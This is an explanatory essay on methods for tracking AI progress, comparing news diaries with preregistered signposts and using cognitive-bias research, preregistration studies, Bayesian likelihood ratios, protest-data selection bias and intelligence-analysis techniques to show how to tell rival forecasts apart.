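# News diaries and preregistered signposts for tracking AI progress

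## Two ways of keeping track of AI progress

Tracking AI progress means following what AI systems can do, and what people use them for, closely enough to test one's expectations about the technology. Laboratories, governments, investors and many private individuals do it, and they disagree despite having plenty of material. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND of attempts to predict when AI will match people at most paid work, reports that people with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. It attributes part of this disagreement, but not all of it, to differing definitions. How people gather their evidence probably explains some of the rest.

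Suppose two people want to know whether AI is moving fast. One reads the news and every Friday saves whatever impressed her that week, such as a proof of an open problem, a record score, or a video of an agent building a working program. By December she has a couple of hundred items. The other wrote ten predictions in January, each with a date, and by December some have come true and some have not.

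The first person keeps a *news diary*, a running collection of AI results chosen after they appear. The second person uses *indicators*, which are any observable events or quantities that someone follows over time. A common indicator is the best score on a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test tasks with a score), though Sarma and colleagues put the useful life of many leading benchmarks at under two years, after which scores are too high to distinguish between systems. An indicator becomes a *signpost* when the person following it sets a threshold, a date and a judge in advance, and when people with rival views give the outcome different probabilities. "AI companies will release new models by June" fails the last condition. It has a date and anyone could judge it, but nobody learns anything when it happens because everybody expects it.

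### Confirmation bias

Either of these people could end the year more convinced of what they believed at the start. One well-studied cause is *confirmation bias*, which Nickerson (1998) describes in a review of the psychological literature as seeking or interpreting evidence in a way that favours what one already believes or expects.

In the classic demonstration, reported in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960), the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind, and asked them to find it. They wrote down their own triples, with a reason for each, and after every triple he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it. His rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

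Six students got the rule right first time, 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. The most frequent wrong answer was "numbers going up in twos". A student with this idea tries 8, 10, 12 and then 14, 16, 18, and would keep hearing yes, because every triple that goes up in twos also fits the true rule, which is that the numbers go up. A triple that the guess forbids but the true rule allows, such as 1, 17, 23, exposes the mistake. A triple that breaks both rules, such as 6, 4, 2, gets a "no" but doesn't show that the guess is wrong. The six successful students tried 8 triples on average before announcing a rule, while the 22 tried 3.68. The six also tried more triples that didn't fit their own stated ideas, on average 1.79 for every one that did, compared with 0.24 for the 22. After Wason rejected a rule, the next triple still fitted that rule in just over half of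 the cases, and three students announced the same rule again in different words.

Wason designed the task so that confirming tests would almost certainly mislead, and later psychologists have pointed out that testing cases where one expects a yes is often sensible. So we can't use the 22 to estimate how often people go wrong in ordinary life. But they were in much the same position as the diary keeper. If she suspects that AI is advancing rapidly and looks for impressive results, she is doing the equivalent of testing 8, 10, 12, because she will find such results whether progress is rapid or merely steady.

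That is biased search, while biased interpretation happens once people have the evidence. Researchers at Stanford University showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment two invented studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. For half of the readers, the researchers swapped the two studies' findings. After reading the details, almost everyone returned to their original opinion. They judged the study that supported their side to be better done, and gave specific reasons. Sceptics do the same when they call a test meaningless after a model passes it, as do enthusiasts when they call it unfair after a model fails it.

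Memory is also biased. In one experiment, believers in extrasensory perception who read about results that went against it remembered significantly less than other readers did, and some recalled the results as favourable. People also misremember their own forecasts. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked people to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. As Bernstein et al. (2016) recount in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias*, people who had thought a meeting with Mao unlikely remembered having thought it likely. This is hindsight bias. Strictly speaking, it is a separate error, since memory drifts towards the outcome and not towards an old belief, but it does similar damage for someone tracking AI. *Hindsight bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong,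 quotes Fischhoff's later remark that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them give their theories "inordinately weak tests" and find little reason to change them.

A news diary helps mainly with memory. A dated entry shows what its keeper saw and thought at the time, even if she would later like to remember it differently. The Defense Intelligence Agency's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2008), a handbook for American intelligence analysts, similarly recommends recording one's evaluation of each piece of evidence so that recent reports do not crowd out older ones and earlier doubts do not get lost. A diary does almost nothing to prevent biased search, because the keeper picks the entries from news that others have already filtered. It also does little to prevent biased interpretation.

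Signposts also preserve the original forecast. Their main strength is that they guard against biased interpretation, because the forecaster decided in January what would count and somebody else can judge whether it happened. They help with search in one respect, because the forecaster has to look for each of the ten events and record the ones that did not happen, which a diary has no natural place for. The same handbook also recommends signposts for analysts who have worked on one subject for so long that they miss the significance of small changes. But choosing the ten events is itself a kind of search, and a forecaster can fill the list with events that were going to happen anyway. Only the diary will pick up developments that nobody thought of in January.

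Simply resolving to be careful seems to help little. In one experiment, people had ten hours to work out the laws governing objects on a computer screen. None of them managed it, and teaching some of them how to test hypotheses properly made almost no difference.

### Preregistration

Scientists have the same trouble with their own results, and many now deal with it by *preregistration*, which means publicly recording a prediction or test plan, in a form that can't be changed, before anyone knows the result. In *The Preregistration Revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2017) distinguish prediction, where new data can prove an idea wrong, from postdiction, where the researcher already has the data and looks for an idea that fits. They want both, because postdiction helps researchers find possibilities they had not considered. The harm comes from presenting postdiction as prediction,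 which researchers often do without realizing it. By this standard, a news diary is a source of postdictions, which is fine as long as its keeper recognizes them as postdictions.

To preregister a study, a researcher writes down the hypothesis, the design, the number of observations, the outcome that will count and the statistical test, and posts them to an independent registry before seeing any outcomes. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* lists a further requirement, that the researcher then report every planned analysis, including those that found nothing.

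Preregistration is meant to remove choices that researchers could otherwise make after looking at the data. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated studies of an effect that does not exist. With a single fixed test at the usual threshold, 5% of such studies find an effect by chance. The rate rises to 9.5% if researchers may choose between two outcome measures or their average, 7.7% if they may add ten observations per group after a failed first try, 11.7% if they may adjust for gender, and 12.6% if they may drop one of three conditions. With all four options, it is 61%. Researchers can make any of these choices without being dishonest. Simmons and his colleagues also ran a real experiment on 20 students and, using legitimate statistics, "found" that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" had made people nearly a year and a half younger.

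Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large heart-disease trials funded by one US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered in advance, and 17 of them showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered, and 2 of them showed such a benefit. Yet 12 of those 25 showed a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so nearly half might have reported a success if the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards. Other things also changed around 2000, including, some argue, the supply of effective new drugs, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

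Later evidence is mixed. Brodeur and colleagues' *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (2024) found no evidence that registration alone reduces the massaging of results in economics, but did find signs of a reduction where researchers also filed an analysis plan. *Preregistration in practice*, which compared psychology studies with and without registration, found larger samples in the registered ones but no robust evidence of less massaging. Maziarz's review of this literature, *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, concludes that the gain depends on how strict the plan is. Plans are often vague, and researchers often depart from them without saying so.

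Nosek and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts that a treatment will improve health, measures five outcomes, and afterwards decides that the one that improved was the relevant one. A January forecast as vague as "AI will transform science this year" would leave the forecaster at least as much room to decide afterwards what counts as success.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

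A signpost that comes true should change somebody's mind by some amount, and probability theory gives the amount. Suppose that on the fast view AI agents will soon do most software work unaided, while on the slow view they will need close supervision for many years. The signpost is that by 31 December an AI agent completes a software project of several weeks' length without human help, and a named outside engineer accepts the result. (Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar event as a cue for rethinking long timelines.) People who hold the fast view give it 60%, people who hold the slow view 15%. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of an observation on one view divided by its probability on the other, here 60/15 = 4. Bayes' rule in odds form is then

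posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

where the prior odds are what a person believed before the observation and the posterior odds what they should believe after it. A reader who starts at odds of 1 to 2 on the fast view, a probability of one third, moves to 4 to 2 if the event happens, which is a probability of two thirds. If December ends without it, the ratio is 40/85, or about 0.47. The odds fall to roughly 0.24 to 1 and the probability to 19%.

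If an event is more likely on the fast view than on the slow one, its absence is more likely on the slow view. The event can therefore count as evidence for the fast view only if its absence would count against it. These possible changes in confidence balance out on average, so the reader can't expect in advance to become more convinced of either view. In this example, the reader should give the event a 30% chance before the date (a third of 60% plus two thirds of 15%). Their expected confidence in the fast view after the date is 0.30 × 0.667 + 0.70 × 0.190, which equals the one third they started with.

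An observation is *diagnostic* when its likelihood ratio is far from one. Training slides for intelligence analysts from the firm Pherson Associates (2012) come close to this idea. They define an indicator of X, more narrowly than above, as a set of observable facts that would be very unlikely to occur together without X. This definition covers the denominator of the ratio, but the numerator matters too, because an event that is improbable both with and without X may provide little evidence either way.

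By the same rule, a diary entry such as "I found several striking AI results this week" is close to certain on both the fast and slow views, so the ratio is near one and two hundred such weeks add up to very little. A single entry can still be highly diagnostic if the views really did differ about it, but the keeper has to supply the two probabilities after the event, when hindsight has influenced both camps. If people on the slow side now say they would have given the software project 50%, the ratio shrinks from 4 to 1.2, and the same event raises the reader's probability for the fast view from one third to 37.5% instead of two thirds. The January figures of 60% and 15% are only judgements, and the two sides may argue over them, but they do so before either side knows which answer would suit it.

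### Methods in between

Many practices fall between the diary and the list of signposts. One of the simplest is to keep a private prompt, such as a logic puzzle or a request for a small working game, and try it on every new model. The prompt's owner registers nothing, sets no date and usually sets no threshold. But she chooses the task before the model comes out, and if she runs it on every release, she collects failures as well as successes.

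*The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* (Ledgerwood, 2018) distinguishes registering a prediction, which makes clear how someone arrived at a hypothesis, from registering a plan, which makes clear how the evidence came about. The January forecaster has predictions, while the owner of the prompt has the beginnings of a plan and no guess about the results. She grades each answer without criteria written in advance, so her standards can drift. Nobody else can check her, but she has a reason to keep the prompt private, since a published prompt can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. Before the next release, she could write down what a passing answer must contain, which would take a few minutes and prevent much of the drift.

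Other methods fall between a news diary and a preregistered signpost. Someone who records the top AI story from the same three outlets every Monday, whether or not it is impressive, is keeping a diary, but with much of the selection process fixed in advance. A January prediction that AI will "make big strides in medicine" by December sets a date, but is otherwise closer to a diary entry because someone still has to choose which developments count.

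## Keeping a news diary and correcting for what it leaves out

A diary that records only successes can still settle some arguments. One correct proof refutes the claim that no AI system can prove an open theorem, regardless of how many attempts failed first or why the diarist saved it. But most disagreements about AI are about how often systems succeed, at what cost, and how soon they will succeed reliably, and a list of successes is much weaker evidence on those questions than it looks.

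A diary catches developments that nobody thought to list, and an entry takes only a couple of minutes to write. It can also preserve details that later accounts leave out, such as which version of a model produced a result and what informed people thought of it that week. One public spreadsheet, for instance, collected examples of AI speeding up AI research. Its compiler thought nobody was following this work as a whole because it was scattered across separate research areas.

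### Four filters between an attempt and an entry

Sociologists who study protest have worked for decades from what is in effect a very large news diary, because newspapers are often their only continuous record. *Where Do We Stand with Newspaper Data?* (Ortiz, Myers and colleagues, 2005) describes three nested sets: all the protests that took place, those that at least one newspaper reported, and those that a researcher found and entered in a dataset. Neither of the smaller sets is a random sample. AI news involves two more stages of selection, because the developer decides what to try and then what to publish before a journalist hears of a result.

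Whoever tests an AI system chooses the tasks and the number of attempts. The Erdős problems are a public list of open questions in mathematics, so outsiders can at least see which tasks were available. With most announcements, nobody outside the company knows whether the system had one attempt or ten thousand. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) catalogues 44 ways researchers can inflate results without outright fraud, and several of them amount to hiding attempts. For example, a researcher can train the same model many times from different random starting points, called seeds, and report the best one. Choosing the best of 10,000 seeds produced a spurious gain of 1.82% on a standard image-recognition test. A researcher can also keep rewording a prompt and show only the best answer.

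When they publish, developers can withhold poor results, choose which benchmarks to report, and decide how to present a rival. Leech and colleagues note that when Google launched Gemini, it compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on school mathematics problems. Gemini's score came from taking the majority of 32 answers to each problem, while GPT-4 Turbo's came from ordinary prompting with five worked examples. Google also advertised scores for the largest version, Gemini Ultra, when only selected partners could use it, so others couldn't repeat the tests. The catalogue also includes the claim, since withdrawn, that GPT-4 scored perfectly on exam questions from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A diary keeper who saved that claim the week it appeared and never went back to it would still have it in her diary. Leech and colleagues present these cases as proof that such things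 happen, but they don't estimate how often or claim that most reported performance is spurious.

Journalists then choose from what developers publish, and the keeper chooses from what journalists write. Her purpose affects what she chooses. When the compiler released the spreadsheet, a reader who welcomed it listed convincing sceptics first among its possible uses. The compiler replied that it was partly for outreach but mostly for forecasting. Twenty good examples, with no failed attempts among them, are enough to persuade someone, but a forecaster also needs to know how many groups tried the same thing and failed. The reader had also shared the list to collect more examples, a method more likely to turn up successes than failures.

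The number of entries that a keeper can expect in a month is therefore a product:

entries = attempts × success rate × share published × share the press repeats × share the keeper saves

Only the success rate measures how good the systems are. If a diary has twice as many entries in autumn as in spring, the systems may have improved, but developers may also have made twice as many attempts, a newspaper may have hired an AI correspondent, or the diary's keeper may have become more interested in AI.

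### What undeclared attempts do to the likelihood ratio

Suppose a system succeeds at a hard task in 2% of attempts on an optimistic view and 0.2% on a pessimistic one. A developer declares beforehand that it will make one attempt, and the attempt succeeds. The likelihood ratio is 0.02/0.002 = 10, so a reader who gave the optimistic view a probability of one third should now give it 83%.

Now suppose the developer makes 1,000 attempts, mentions none of them, and announces a success. An outsider learns only that at least one attempt worked. The probability of that is

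1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the success rate and n the number of attempts. On the optimistic view this is so close to 1 that the chance of no success at all is under two in a billion. On the pessimistic view it is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.865. The ratio is 1.16, and the same reader should move from 33% to 37%.

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, optimistic view | Chance of at least one success, pessimistic view | Ratio for "at least one success" | Ratio for "exactly one success" |
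|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.2% | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 18.3% | 2.0% | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| 100 | 86.7% | 18.1% | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 86.5% | 1.16 | 0.00000013 |

The headline could be the same in all four cases. The last column applies when the developer publishes the full count of attempts. One success in 100 declared attempts slightly favours the optimistic view. From 128 attempts, a single success favours the pessimistic view, and at 1,000 it favours that view overwhelmingly, because the optimist expected about 20 successes.

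Keepers seldom know how many attempts a developer made, and even a slight suspicion that there were many greatly weakens the evidence from an announcement. Suppose the keeper thinks there is a 90% chance that this developer makes single attempts and a 10% chance that it makes a thousand and announces any success. The probability of an announcement is then 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118 on the optimistic view and 0.9 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.865 = 0.088 on the pessimistic one. The ratio between them is 1.34, down from 10 if the keeper were certain of a single attempt. Most announcements come from developers that make a thousand attempts, even if such developers are uncommon, because they nearly always have something to announce and those that make a single attempt rarely do.

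These calculations assume that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Real attempts on one problem with one model tend to fail together, so a thousand of them may amount to far fewer independent ones, and the true ratio would then be higher than 1.16. A system that succeeds once in a thousand tries may still be very useful where a computer can check answers with little computation, as it can with formal proofs, but the diary keeper needs the number of attempts to work out what a success costs.

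### Collections of failures

Sceptics also keep diaries. In 2024 people shared simple questions that chatbots got wrong, such as whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger, or how many r's are in "strawberry". Alexey Guzey, in *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024*, cites four of these to support his feeling that language models are dumb.

Hidden attempts matter here too. Very many people were asking these systems questions, and those who got sensible answers had nothing to post. A system that fails on 2% of simple questions and one that fails on 0.2% will both produce plenty of embarrassing screenshots. A single failure does refute the claim that a system never makes elementary mistakes, but few people believe that.

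Sceptics can also make AI look less capable by testing a weaker model. Leech and colleagues mention debunking papers that quietly tested GPT-3.5 instead of the stronger GPT-4. Famous failures are also hard to follow up, because a developer may train a model on the example that went viral without changing the version number. The evidence for this is only anecdotal, but if it happens, a correct answer to the strawberry question a year later would be weak evidence that the model can count letters. The diary keeper would do better to try a dozen other words.

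Guzey's account is more valuable as a record of how he handled evidence over eight years. In 2020 a critical video about GPT-3 strengthened his belief that neural networks were not really intelligent. By autumn 2022 he believed in them, and he helped start an experiment on whether a network trained to imitate chess players rated 1000, 1100 and 1200 could play like one rated 1300. He expected that it could, and when a collaborator finished the work and found that it couldn't, Guzey dismissed the result. In November he tried an early version of GPT-4 and became convinced that GPT-5 would be artificial general intelligence, meaning roughly AI as capable as people at every kind of task. He kept thinking of rewatching the 2020 video to check its arguments, but he was anxious that he might be wrong again and put it off until late 2023, after he had stopped worrying about AI.

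Guzey wrote most of this down in 2024, so hindsight may have shaped it, but he recorded his December 2022 predictions at the time. One was that he would use GPT-4 for at least 30 minutes a day. By mid-2024 his median was zero. He reports that he used GPT-4 constantly while he was programming every day and stopped when he gave up programming, so the prediction depended on his own work as much as on the model. A reader who saw only the median, without his notes, would have mistaken it for a plain miss for the optimistic view.

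### What newspapers leave out

Researchers have measured the press filter better than the other three, although mostly for protests. To find out what newspapers omit, they need a second record of the same events, and police departments often have one. In *How Events Enter the Public Sphere*, Oliver and Myers (1999) searched the local newspapers in Madison, Wisconsin, for 382 public events from a year of police records. The papers had covered 32% of them, favouring events that were large, involved conflict, took place in central locations or had business sponsors.

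Oliver and Maney (2000) found in *Political Processes and Local Newspaper Coverage of Protest Events* that the same papers covered about 46% of the 242 protests in the records from 1993 to 1996. The papers covered 18% of protests with five people or fewer, 58% of those with 31 to 99, and all nine of those with 500 or more. They also covered 63% of Monday's protests, compared with 38% of Thursday's. Monday is a slow news day, partly because the state legislature doesn't meet.

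The yearly totals are the most troubling result for anyone following a trend, because a reader who counted newspaper stories would have got the direction of change from 1995 to 1996 wrong. Police records show that protests rose sharply in 1995 and rose again in 1996, but the number reported in newspapers peaked in 1995 and then fell back to its earlier level. Oliver and Maney suspected that the presidential election had taken up the space.

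A constant bias would do less harm, because the trend would still be visible. Earl, Martin and colleagues (2004), in *The Use of Newspaper Data in the Study of Collective Action*, point out that even a sample of 5% of events would be fine if it were representative. Their review is fairly favourable to newspapers. They cite several projects in which selection stayed much the same over time, and they doubt that the Madison result extends to national papers. In a reply a year later, Ortiz and colleagues argue that the biases vary between papers, places and periods, which makes them very hard to correct. They cite a study in which the *New York Times* was thirty times more likely to report an event in New York City than one elsewhere. Protest researchers have not settled this, and AI looks like a harder case because press interest in it has changed so much in a few years.

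Newspapers are mostly accurate about the events they report. Earl and colleagues conclude that papers get the basic facts of a protest right when they include them, but are less reliable on impressions and interpretation. The NSPE, a survey of people who had taken part in American protests, shows how accurate reports can still add up to a misleading picture. Protests in the survey had 61 participants on average, while the 978 protests that four large newspapers reported over the same period had roughly 3,000. Yet for the 55 protests that appeared in both sources, the size figures did not differ significantly, and most other details matched too. A diary keeper could likewise find that all her entries are correct and still be wrong by a factor of fifty about the typical case.

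Adding other kinds of sources helps. In three Chinese megacities, Göbel and Steinhardt found 115 times as many protests through social media as through English-language international news, and 74 times as many as through domestic news. But the police records used for comparison also have gaps. For May 1994, researchers in Madison searched the newspapers for every public event, including those unknown to the police. Oliver (2014) reports in *News as Data, News as Action* that 63% of the events they found were only in the newspapers, 15% were only in police records and 22% were in both. So the 32% and 46% are shares of the events the police knew about, and the share of all events is unknown.

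### AI incident databases

Several organisations collect cases in which AI has done harm, and most of them rely on the news. The founders of the AI Incident Database, a public archive of harms and near misses, used cases notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover, because they had no equivalent of the US law that requires the aviation industry to report accidents to a federal regulator. They ask readers to treat the contents as "public incidents", not as all the incidents that occurred. *From Incidents to Insights*, which analysed the database in 2025, counted 962 incidents and 4,743 reports, or about five reports per incident. Developers and users of the systems can respond officially in the database, but very few have done so.

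In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) expect the archive to contain too many cases from wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reporting, and too few from inside private organisations or from ordinary administration. They tell researchers not to present counts as safety rates without a measure of exposure, such as miles driven for self-driving cars. They add that a lack of records is not evidence that a country or industry has had no incidents. A company's total may also rise simply because editors merged two versions of its name.

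Reading more news doesn't remove these problems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, detects incidents with a service that processes over 150,000 English-language articles a day. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* reports that some risks get more coverage over time while others get relatively less. Either the harms or the reporting may have changed, and article counts can't show which. The Madison case is a reason to hesitate before inferring even the direction of a trend from a modest change in such a count. The first documented case of a new kind of harm is more informative, because it shows that the harm can happen.

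### Rules for entries

The keeper of a news diary cannot control what developers attempt or what journalists cover, but she can record enough to account for both, and she can be disciplined in her own choices.

The diary keeper should first write an inclusion rule, before she sees the week's news. It might admit any result that a named specialist describes as new for AI, if it appears in one of five listed sources. The incident database's editors use a similar test, which requires a specific event, actual or narrowly avoided harm, and an AI system without which the harm would probably not have happened in the same way. They also file later articles about an event under the existing record. In a diary, this would stop one proof covered by six outlets from becoming six entries. A strict rule would sometimes exclude the surprises that make a diary worth having, so the keeper needs a separate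 page for items that fall outside it.

Each entry should give the number of attempts behind the result and who chose the task. Often these will be unknown, in which case the keeper should treat the result as little more than proof that success is possible. The entry should also include the date and the model version, although the version name may not be enough. Leech and colleagues cite a dataset of 63 commercial AI services in which more than 60% changed substantially in performance over time.

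The keeper should also write down how likely she would have thought the result a month earlier, and how likely people on each side would have thought it. Hindsight will already have biased these estimates, but probably less than it will have by December. To avoid this bias, she can write down on the first of each month what she expects to read by the end of it.

Every entry needs a search for contrary cases. Atherton and McGregor advise editors who may be leaning towards a conclusion to ask what evidence would change the classification, and then to look for contrary reporting. For a diary, this means spending ten minutes after saving a success looking for failures on the same sort of task, and vice versa. Guzey already knew of a video that was a contrary case but didn't watch it for over a year, and a fixed rule might have made him watch it sooner.

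A diary keeper can use random sampling to check how selective she is. Once a week she can number every item in a fixed feed, pick three at random, and record them whether or not they are interesting. If her chosen entries are nearly all breakthroughs and the random ones are mostly small improvements and product notices, the difference is a rough measure of her selectivity. She should also pick the day at random. Some protest researchers saved time by reading only Monday editions, which cover weekend demonstrations well but tend to miss strikes and student protests. Three random items a week will almost never include the most important event of the year, so she should record them alongside her chosen entries and label which are random.

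The keeper should also check later whether entries held up. Every six months she can draw twenty old ones at random and find out whether anyone repeated the result, whether its authors withdrew it, and whether the system can do the same thing on new examples. If five of the twenty have failed, the best estimate of the whole diary's failure rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 49%. That is imprecise, but enough to correct a keeper who had assumed nearly everything was sound. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to revise or remove a record when later reporting undermines it. In a private diary it is better to mark the failed entry and leave it in place, because the mistakes show which sources and kinds of claim to distrust.

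An entry made this way takes perhaps fifteen minutes instead of two, and a keeper who finds that too much may give up within a few months. If she has time for only one extra line, she should record what she expected beforehand. She can look up the number of attempts or check for a withdrawal months later, but by then she won't reliably remember how surprised she was.

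## Choosing signposts that tell rival views apart

A forecaster who writes down her expectations every month may learn little if the people who disagree with her expect the same things. She has to start from the rival views and look for events on which their predictions differ. Intelligence services teach their analysts a procedure for this. It may or may not improve their judgements, but anyone can follow it, and simple arithmetic fixes its weakest step.

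### The procedure in the intelligence handbooks

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* includes a technique for watching "indicators or signposts of change", and *Structured Intelligence Analysis Techniques*, by Çencen, Kocamanoğlu and Berk, gives its steps. The analyst first names a set of competing hypotheses. For each one, she makes a separate list of the activities, statements and events she would expect to see if it were true. She reviews and updates the lists on a regular schedule, noting which items have changed. She judges the hypothesis with the most changed items to be the most likely.

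Çencen and his co-authors apply the technique to an imaginary "State A" that may be sliding into political instability. They score each indicator every quarter from 1 (negligible concern) to 5 (serious concern). Over seven quarters, concern about the state's internal security rises from 3 to 5, and concern about its foreign support from 2 to 5. No score rises by more than one point in a single quarter, so an analyst without the earlier scores could easily miss the change.

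The last step is the weak one, because it counts changed indicators without weighting them by how well they separate the hypotheses. Ten changes that every hypothesis predicts would outweigh one change that only a single hypothesis predicts. The State A table also lists environmental damage, food and energy problems, and readiness for natural disasters under both the economy and the environment, with identical scores, so anyone adding up the changes would count these three twice.

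The Defense Intelligence Agency's handbook is stricter about the hypotheses, which must not overlap and must together cover every reasonable possibility, so that the analyst can divide 100% of her belief among them. It borrows the idea of working with several hypotheses from the geologist T. C. Chamberlin, who wrote in 1897 that people grow attached to a single explanation much as parents do to a child. The handbook also has the analyst draw an *event tree*, which splits each hypothesis into the steps that could lead to it, and decide what would show which path events had taken at each fork. It warns that an adversary may still choose an option that nobody put on the tree.

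One of its smaller rules is useful for comparing views of AI. An analyst filling in a table of an adversary's options completes one column for every option before starting the next. If she finished her favourite option first, she would have a complete story about it before considering the others.

### Discarding indicators that fit every view

Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson, whose textbook collected many of these techniques, add a step that corrects most of the problems caused by counting indicators. The analyst rates how likely each indicator would be under every hypothesis, not only the one whose list it came from. She then discards any indicator that is about equally likely under all of them and keeps the diagnostic ones.

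Removing signposts that both views predict can shorten a list drastically. Someone who expects AI to take over AI research might write down that laboratories will buy more chips, that new models will set records, and that executives will boast that their engineers now write little code by hand. All of these would probably happen whether she was right or AI remained a very good tool that people had to direct, so they can't help her decide between the two views.

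Analysts also check that an indicator is observable, valid, reliable and stable, according to IrregularChat Wiki's *Indicators*, which cites a 2015 book by Beebe and Pherson. Roughly, this means that people can see it, it measures what it is supposed to measure, different observers record the same thing, and it stays usable for as long as it is needed. Benchmarks often fail the stability test because they have short useful lives, and what happens inside AI companies is often not observable.

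### A table for three views of AI

Two essays from November 2026 show how the method works on a current dispute. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, Patel had put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason for the change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A third possibility is that progress stalls.

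As they stand, these positions overlap. Kapoor and his colleagues take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research, and merely decline to assume that it ends in superintelligence. They could see Patel's forecast about researchers come true and keep their own thesis. To assign probabilities that add up to one, a forecaster has to draw sharper lines than the essays do, for example:

- *Automation*: by the end of 2028, AI systems carry out AI research at a leading laboratory without needing people to direct it.
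- *Institutions*: that has not happened, but capabilities have kept growing at no less than half their recent rate.
- *Stall*: that has not happened, and capabilities have grown more slowly than that.

The institutions view in this list is narrower than what Kapoor and his colleagues believe and leaves out their main claim, about effects on society. A forecaster who cares most about that claim would need a different set of three.

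She then chooses candidate signposts and, taking them one at a time, estimates how probable each would be if each view were true. The numbers below are invented. She starts by giving each view a probability of one third.

| Signpost, by 31 December 2027 | Automation | Institutions | Stall | The three views if met | The three views if missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit: an outside auditor confirms that an AI system chose and ran the experiments behind a clear improvement to a leading model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.62, 0.31, 0.08 | 0.12, 0.35, 0.53 |
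| Record: a new model sets a record on some well-known benchmark | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| Staff: a leading laboratory employs fewer human researchers than a year earlier | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.56, 0.11, 0.33 | 0.24, 0.43, 0.33 |

The last two columns apply Bayes' rule to three views instead of two. The equal starting probabilities cancel out, so each view's new probability is the chance it gave the outcome, divided by the sum of all three chances. For the audit, the chances are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, which add up to 1.3, so the automation view rises to 0.8/1.3, or 0.62. If the date passes without the event, she uses the chances of a miss, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, which add up to 1.7. The automation view then falls to 0.2/1.7, or 0.12.

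The benchmark record changes nothing, whether it happens or not. It would still make headlines, and a diary keeper would still save it.

The audit mainly separates the automation and stall views. The institutions view stays close to one third whatever the audit finds, so the staff signpost is a better test of it. An automated laboratory might well let researchers go, while a laboratory with fast-improving tools and a shortage of good ideas would probably hire more. But a company short of money would also cut staff, so staff cuts get a probability of 0.3 under the stall view, which equals the average across the three views. The stall view's probability therefore stays the same whether or not the cuts happen, and the signpost separates only the automation and institutions views.

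Suppose the forecaster adds a second signpost with the same probabilities as the audit, such as a confirmed case of an AI system designing a better training method, and both come true. If she treats them as independent, she multiplies 0.8 by 0.8, 0.4 by 0.4 and 0.1 by 0.1, and the automation view rises to 79%. With five such signposts it would reach 97%. But one strong model could easily bring about all five in the same month. She should instead estimate how likely each later signpost is on each view *given that the earlier ones have already happened*. If those probabilities are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8 for the training method, the automation view rises from 62% to only 63%. The Defense Intelligence Agency's handbook has the same rule for steps in a scenario, where the probability of each step depends on whether another has occurred.

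A short list of signposts from different sources is therefore usually more useful than a long list of test scores. The audit depends on what a model can do, while the staff figure depends on what a company decides to do about it. The two are still related, since a laboratory that has automated its research has more reason to cut jobs, but less closely than two coding benchmarks are.

### Signposts for a plan

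Some people follow AI because their plans depend on it, and they may have no theory about its future. They can use a method that RAND originally developed for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) divides it into five steps. Planners list the assumptions on which a plan depends, work out which could fail within the period the plan covers, and define signposts that would show an assumption becoming more or less secure. They then look for *shaping actions* to influence whether the assumption fails, and *hedging actions* to prepare for its failure.

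For example, a translation agency might sign a ten-year lease on the assumption that clients will keep paying people to check machine translations. Its signpost could be the share of new orders that ask for a human check, with a warning level of one half. The signpost is there to help the agency judge whether it will be able to pay the rent, so it doesn't need to settle whether Patel is right.

Dewar and colleagues found that the hardest part was making a signpost unambiguous. In one of their imagined futures, the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's policeman. A single UN intervention would not show that this was happening, and they thought that even interventions in all of the next seven budding conflicts would leave room for doubt. Signposts about weapons were easier, because armies usually demonstrate a technology some time before they field it, which gives a rough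 timetable. With AI, it is fairly easy to see whether a model can do a task, but much harder to see whether organisations are limiting AI's effects, as Kapoor and his colleagues argue they do.

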